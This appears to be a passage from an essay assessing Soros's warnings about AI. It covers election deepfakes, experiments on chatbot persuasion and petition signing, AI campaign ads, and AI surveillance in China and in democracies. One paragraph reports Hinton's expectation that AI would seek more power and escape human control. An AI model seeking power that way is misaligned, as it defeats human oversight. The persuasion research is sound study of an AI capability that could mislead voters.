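Campaigners and others used AI widely in the 2024 elections. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organisation based in Zürich, recorded 215 incidents in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025). Incidents occurred in 80% of the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024, and the panel classed 69% of the incidents as harmful. It built the database from media reports, so the 69% figure partly reflects what journalists chose to cover. The panel said the effect on any particular election remained difficult to measure.

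Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. A candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an educational organisation, in which ordinary editing tricks outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one in misinformation about the US election.

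The best-known American case was a phone message in a cloned voice of President Joe Biden, telling Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in their primary. It reached up to 25,000 people, according to the Munich Security Conference. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who made it needed 20 minutes and one dollar. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. In Slovakia, days before the 2023 election, a fake recording appeared in which a liberal party leader seemed to be planning to rig the vote. His party unexpectedly lost, but nobody knows whether the recording was the reason.

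In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell (2025) told a British parliamentary committee that researchers had found no conclusive evidence that misleading AI content had a meaningful effect on election results anywhere in 2024. Such content was scarce compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw it often agreed with it already. But some users became unsure whether genuine material was authentic. In the United States, two of the main false stories before the vote, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not depend on AI to spread.

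Soros was therefore right that people would use AI in these elections, but the evidence does not support his prediction that it would be important. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (2025) notes, however, that researchers lack the data to establish how much influence AI had. They could easily have missed a small effect in a close contest.

### When the machine can argue back

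Kapoor and Narayanan expect better technology to make little difference because, they argue, people look for misinformation that fits their views, and those who disagree with it are extremely hard to convince. This may be true of fake pictures in a social media feed, but a chatbot can answer a sceptic's objections.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. An AI system or a person then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, and they rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic. Professional canvassers took part in a later, similar experiment.

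| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above control | AI's further lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours. Coaching with the AI system that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. Speed seems to explain much of AI's advantage. AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

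The faster system could fit in about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slower one. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from false ones, since their sense that a partner had lied barely correlated with the share of that partner's claims that were false (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

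This is a serious problem for the truth requirement, because voters cannot punish deception they do not notice. Simon and Altay point to a more encouraging meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were good at spotting false news and, if anything, too sceptical of true news. Judging one news item may simply be easier than judging dozens of claims in 15 minutes. Soros's hope of inoculating the public also looks doubtful in one respect, since earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

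Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions as well as opinions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had AI systems ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a short conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Signing increased mainly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who did not. A campaign might therefore use AI to mobilise its supporters even where it cannot convert its opponents. But signing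 a petition takes less effort than voting, and neither team measured votes.

Both teams also paid their participants. Outside a survey, a campaign would first have to get a voter to spend several minutes talking to its chatbot. This makes Soros's 2018 argument about attention more relevant to AI persuasion than his warning about deepfakes. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, so the companies that run them already have their attention.

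### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Spending on broadcasting AI-made television ads reached nearly $80 million in the 2026 US midterm election cycle, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites this figure. By comparison, all campaign spending in the 2024 cycle came to more than $15 billion.

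Campaigns also use AI in their ordinary material. Gueorguieva and colleagues collected websites, emails and posts on X from a set of 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. Their detection tools flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-made, with an increase over the period. These figures are rough. In a trial on 340 images, half of which earlier research had labelled as AI-made, the image detector's result differed from the label about one time in five.

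Candidates rarely disclosed their use of AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues reviewed 505 posts with flagged images and found no disclosures. Many states have laws on election deepfakes, but The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) notes that most require only disclosure, and they generally cover only materially deceptive content. An undisclosed AI picture need not be deceptive. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) describes consultants and influencers who make their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble. Soros's rule that voters should punish lies does not apply to such material, which may still be manipulative in his sense.

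The spending and the share of AI content don't show how many votes changed. To measure that, researchers would have to show AI-made ads to randomly chosen voters and compare those voters with others who did not see the ads. Simon and Altay describe an experiment of this kind with ordinary social media ads, aimed at about two million persuadable voters. Those shown the ads saw an average of 754 each over eight months, and the effect on turnout was very small.

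## Why Soros says AI favours closed societies

Platforms collect data about their users to hold their attention and sell advertising. A government with the same data could use it to find its critics. At Davos in January 2018, Soros warned that authoritarian states might ally with the largest technology companies, which he calls IT monopolies. At Davos a year later, he explained what such states could do with AI and concluded that it gives closed societies a built-in advantage over open ones.

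### The argument in steps

Soros never set out the whole argument in one place, but his speeches of 2018, 2019 and 2022 contain these steps:

1. Companies and states both gather data about people. If they pool the data, corporate surveillance merges with state surveillance.
2. Algorithms can use the pooled data to judge whether a person threatens the ruling party, and officials can treat that person accordingly.
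3. Rulers who want to stay in power find such "instruments of control" useful. An open society exists to protect individual freedom, which the same instruments endanger.
4. Open societies therefore have to regulate the companies that make these instruments, while authoritarian governments can declare them "national champions".
5. AI is neutral in theory, because people can use it for good or ill, but in practice it helps repressive regimes more.

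Soros became more certain of the first step in his argument, an alliance between authoritarian states and IT monopolies, without giving new evidence for it. In 2018 he said "There could be an alliance" between them. When he quoted this warning in 2019, he worded it as "An alliance is emerging". He was originally concerned that American companies would compromise themselves to enter the Russian and Chinese markets, but his 2019 speech dealt mainly with China's own companies and government.

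Soros's argument includes a claim about political control and a claim about industry. The second is that Chinese companies caught up with Western ones because their government backed them while open societies held theirs back. But the Chinese government can also hold its companies back. In *George Soros on China*, a speech to the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Soros (2022) said that Xi Jinping had brought private companies under party control and undermined their dynamism. If so, Chinese companies face restraints too, for the party's benefit instead of the public's.

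The claim about control is more plausible, although Soros does not explain exactly how a tool that strengthens Xi in China becomes a "mortal threat" to an open society such as France. China might grow more powerful and dominate other countries, or sell them its technology. Open societies might also adopt such tools themselves. In *Remarks Delivered at the 2022 World Economic Forum in Davos*, Soros noted that Covid-19 had helped to legitimise them because they were useful against the virus. A government that introduces them for a good reason may later misuse them.

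### Hinton's warning and the need for global rules

In February 2023, Soros compared open and closed societies at the Munich Security Conference without mentioning AI. He said repressive states might prevail because they could force their subjects to serve them. By June, AI headed his list of the world's troubles. The release of ChatGPT had started a race between technology companies, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI.

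Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence within five to 20 years and then to realise that it could achieve its goals better by becoming more powerful. This reminded Soros of Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it from flooding the house. Soros agreed with experts who wanted regulation, but he thought the rules had to be enforceable everywhere, since anyone who evaded them would gain an unfair advantage. He considered such rules unattainable because open and closed societies disagree about what to regulate and why. He admitted that he did not know how to stop AI.

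The fear that AI will escape control is in tension with the fear that it will serve dictators. An obedient AI strengthens whoever commands it, so a dictator has reason to refuse limits, but he has reason to accept them if nobody can control AI, because it would then threaten him too. Governments can also agree on a rule without sharing a philosophy. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons while each wanted the other's system to disappear. But they could count missiles from satellites, and it is much harder to check from outside what a data centre is computing.

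Soros had been more hopeful in 2019. He said that the two "cyber-superpowers" might cooperate if Xi and Donald Trump were no longer in power, and he imagined an agreement similar to the treaty that created the United Nations. By 2023 he blamed the conflict between systems rather than particular leaders. His pessimism about enforcement has held up so far. By late 2026 the European Union and some American states had AI laws in force, but no authority could enforce common rules on both the United States and China.

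The June 2023 essay appears to be Soros's most recent statement on AI. It was still the newest essay listed on his website in July 2026.

### His remedies and Beijing's reply

Soros proposed few measures aimed at AI itself in his 2019 speech. He wanted people who value the open society to form an alliance, because he thought governments had too many other interests to preserve it alone. He wanted the United States to stop fighting trade wars with nearly everyone, concentrate on China and crack down on the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. He said they would pose an unacceptable security risk if they dominated 5G networks. He also called for an American economic response to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects.

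Soros placed his main hope in the Chinese people, whom he distinguished sharply from Xi. China experts had told him of a Confucian tradition in which the emperor's advisers must speak out against a bad decision, even at the risk of exile or execution. He thought a new political elite was willing to uphold this tradition. He also thought business leaders might turn against Xi if living standards stopped rising.

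Soros's own experience in China gives some reason for doubt, because the police intimidated people without AI. He opened a foundation there in 1986 with the support of reformers in the government. Their opponents accused him of working for the CIA, and an official from the security police took over as co-director. Applicants noticed that the police were in charge and began to stay away, but nobody dared to tell Soros why until a grantee visited him in New York. He closed the foundation shortly before the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989.

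Hua Chunying, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, called Soros's 2019 remarks "meaningless and not worth refuting", according to Euronews' *China says Soros criticism of Xi is meaningless* (2019). Radio Free Asia's *Chinese President 'Most Dangerous Enemy' of Free Societies* quotes her as adding that it was clear who was "opening doors and building roads" and who was "building walls", apparently a reference to Trump's border wall. She did not address Soros's remarks about surveillance.

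### Did China build the social credit system he described?

Soros's main example was China's social credit system. He said the government would combine all the rapidly growing information about a person in one database, and algorithms would decide whether that person threatened the one-party state. He acknowledged that the system was not fully operational but said its direction was clear.

In 2019 China's social credit system was already different from the one Soros described. In *Untrustworthy*, the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who runs a website that translates Chinese laws, divides it into three parts: financial credit reporting of the kind found in many countries, blacklists for people and companies that break laws and regulations, and moral education about honesty. The government's founding plan does not mention a score for citizens. The system also did little to expand what the state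 collected, since it relied mostly on existing official records, such as licences and penalties.

Soros's mistake was common. In 2017 Daum himself had written that social credit was about integrating the digital footprints people leave in all parts of their lives. Radio Free Asia quoted that passage in its report on the Davos speech. Some cities had also begun to score their residents. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* summarises a study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas of one such city, which they call Meritown. Every adult there started with 1,000 points and gained or lost points under 389 rules. Residents in the top class received benefits such as discounts on heating bills, while those in the lowest faced police monitoring.

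Meritown came closest to what Soros feared. Political offences were the largest category, making up a quarter of the 71 offences serious enough to lower a person's class at once. Most involved petitioning the local government, which is legal in China but unwelcome to officials. Even so, Meritown relied on neighbourhood committee staff to report everyday behaviour, and only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities had systems of this type.

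The central government then retreated. In 2019 its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ruled that cities could use points to reward people but not punish them. The China Story's *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* describes how cities cancelled or quietly abandoned most of their experiments after a further crackdown at the end of 2020. Rongcheng, which had pioneered compulsory scoring, made its scheme voluntary. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more.

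The blacklists remain, and they can be harsh. The largest covers about nine million people who have not obeyed a court judgment, and it can stop them from travelling by plane or high-speed train. The court has blacklisted some companies over unpaid fines of only 500 yuan, about $70. But blacklisting is a way to enforce judgments and doesn't involve calculating a person's loyalty.

The single database that scores everyone has not been built, and authorities still fail to share much of the information they collect. The national social credit law, which the planning agency drafted in 2022, had not passed by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. The government is now concentrating on business. In April 2026 it published a plan to evaluate companies comprehensively, and the law firm CMS expects a unified company score to follow eventually.

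Chinese lawyers objected that the schemes restricted citizens' rights and punished behaviour unrelated to credit. Official media also criticised some of the pilots, and the central authorities responded by limiting the schemes. Testing a policy locally and limiting it after criticism is close to what Popper recommended for open societies. However, the critics could attack a scoring scheme without questioning the party's right to rule.

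### AI in policing and censorship

China's surveillance may still be strong even though one scheme failed. In *China’s social credit score*, Vincent Brussee, then an analyst at the China research institute MERICS in Berlin, asks why Beijing would score its whole population when most people already behave as it wishes and it can use covert tools against dissidents. He thinks the myth of the score distracts people from this more invasive surveillance.

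Chinese police have used AI in this selective way. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the authorities in one Chinese city had run facial recognition software about 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how AI has since spread through Chinese policing, courts and prisons.

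Language models have also changed censorship because they can recognise a complaint that contains no forbidden word. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples assembled for a model to search for sensitive content. The examples included a lament about rural poverty and a business owner's complaint about police extorting entrepreneurs. TechCrunch could not establish who built the system.

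*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of AI on protest using news reports of unrest in China and almost three million government procurement contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology worked, the researchers used the weather, which affects how readily people protest. Weather that normally favoured protest had less effect where the authorities had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won contracts also produced more new software afterwards, including for commercial customers.

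This is the best evidence for Soros's argument, and it supports the claims about both control and industry. But news reports may miss protests where the authorities are best at hiding them. The study also covers only China, so it cannot show that open societies gain less from AI than closed ones do. And a fall in protest does not mean that people have fewer grievances or that the government rules better.

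### What rulers do not learn from surveillance

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may make autocrats' misperceptions worse. Autocrats have always struggled to find out what is happening, because their subjects are afraid to say. Machine learning, which draws conclusions from huge amounts of data, only seems to solve this problem, because the regime has shaped those data. If an algorithm sends more police to watch a minority, they will record more offences by its members. The new records will then seem to confirm that the minority is dangerous, and the ruler will trust this distorted picture because a machine produced it.

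This is a reflexive feedback loop of the kind Soros found in financial markets, although he did not apply the idea to AI in this way. He did provide the main premise at the Hoover Institution, where he said that people were too intimidated to give Xi unwelcome news, so the gap between Xi's beliefs and reality had grown. In Davos that May, he said China ought to benefit from AI because it collected personal data more aggressively than any country in history, but that it was not benefiting. In both speeches, he therefore claimed that AI helps repressive regimes and predicted that the most advanced of them would fail.

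Soros's two positions are compatible if AI helps rulers keep power without helping them govern well. He never drew this distinction or asked whether better surveillance helps rulers correct their errors or only suppress the consequences. The answer probably depends on what a ruler needs to know. Cameras and phone records can identify the people who gather outside a failed property developer's office, but a ruler cannot learn from them that the housing boom depended on unsustainable credit. Some monitoring does reveal policy failures. Air sensors, for example, can expose officials who have lied about pollution. But a system that removes complaints about corrupt police also removes the information a government needs to stop the corruption.

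Repression can even make the tools less accurate. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested censorship models on Chinese data. The more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurate the models were, because people who hide their opinions leave little for a model to learn from. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people began to say what they thought.

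China's Zero Covid policy tested some of this. In May 2022 Soros predicted that Xi would never reverse the policy because he could not admit a mistake. Nine months later, in Munich, Soros reported that Xi had suddenly abandoned it in response to popular pressure. People had protested in several cities in November 2022 despite the cameras. The regime corrected its error, but late and with so little preparation that infections overwhelmed hospitals. Soros had also doubted that Xi would win a third term as party leader, but Xi won it in October 2022. A ruler can survive very large mistakes, and he may persist in them for longer if AI prevents the protests that would have forced him to change policy.

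### Surveillance inside democracies

Open societies also use AI surveillance, so its adoption doesn't neatly separate them from closed ones. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that governments in at least 75 of 176 countries were using the technology, including 51% of liberal democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Richer countries can more easily afford it, however, and the count doesn't show how governments use it.

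The difference lies mainly in what happens after an abuse. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a suspect. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that its police would not arrest people based on a match alone. Daum points out that China lacks both independent courts that could check the police in this way and free media to draw attention to abuses. Williams still spent about 30 hours in custody, and others may never learn that software led the police to them.

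Daum also thinks a caricature of China makes democracies complacent, because almost anything looks acceptable beside an all-seeing algorithm that scores every citizen. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring, which China also pledged to ban in a United Nations agreement. The act is less strict on live facial recognition, which police actually use. It restricts use in public places except for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks, and the act does not cover national security.

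Countries that are neither fully open nor fully closed may be the most exposed. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. In March 2025, Hungary passed a law that banned the Budapest Pride march and allowed police to identify participants with facial recognition, though tens of thousands of people still marched that June.
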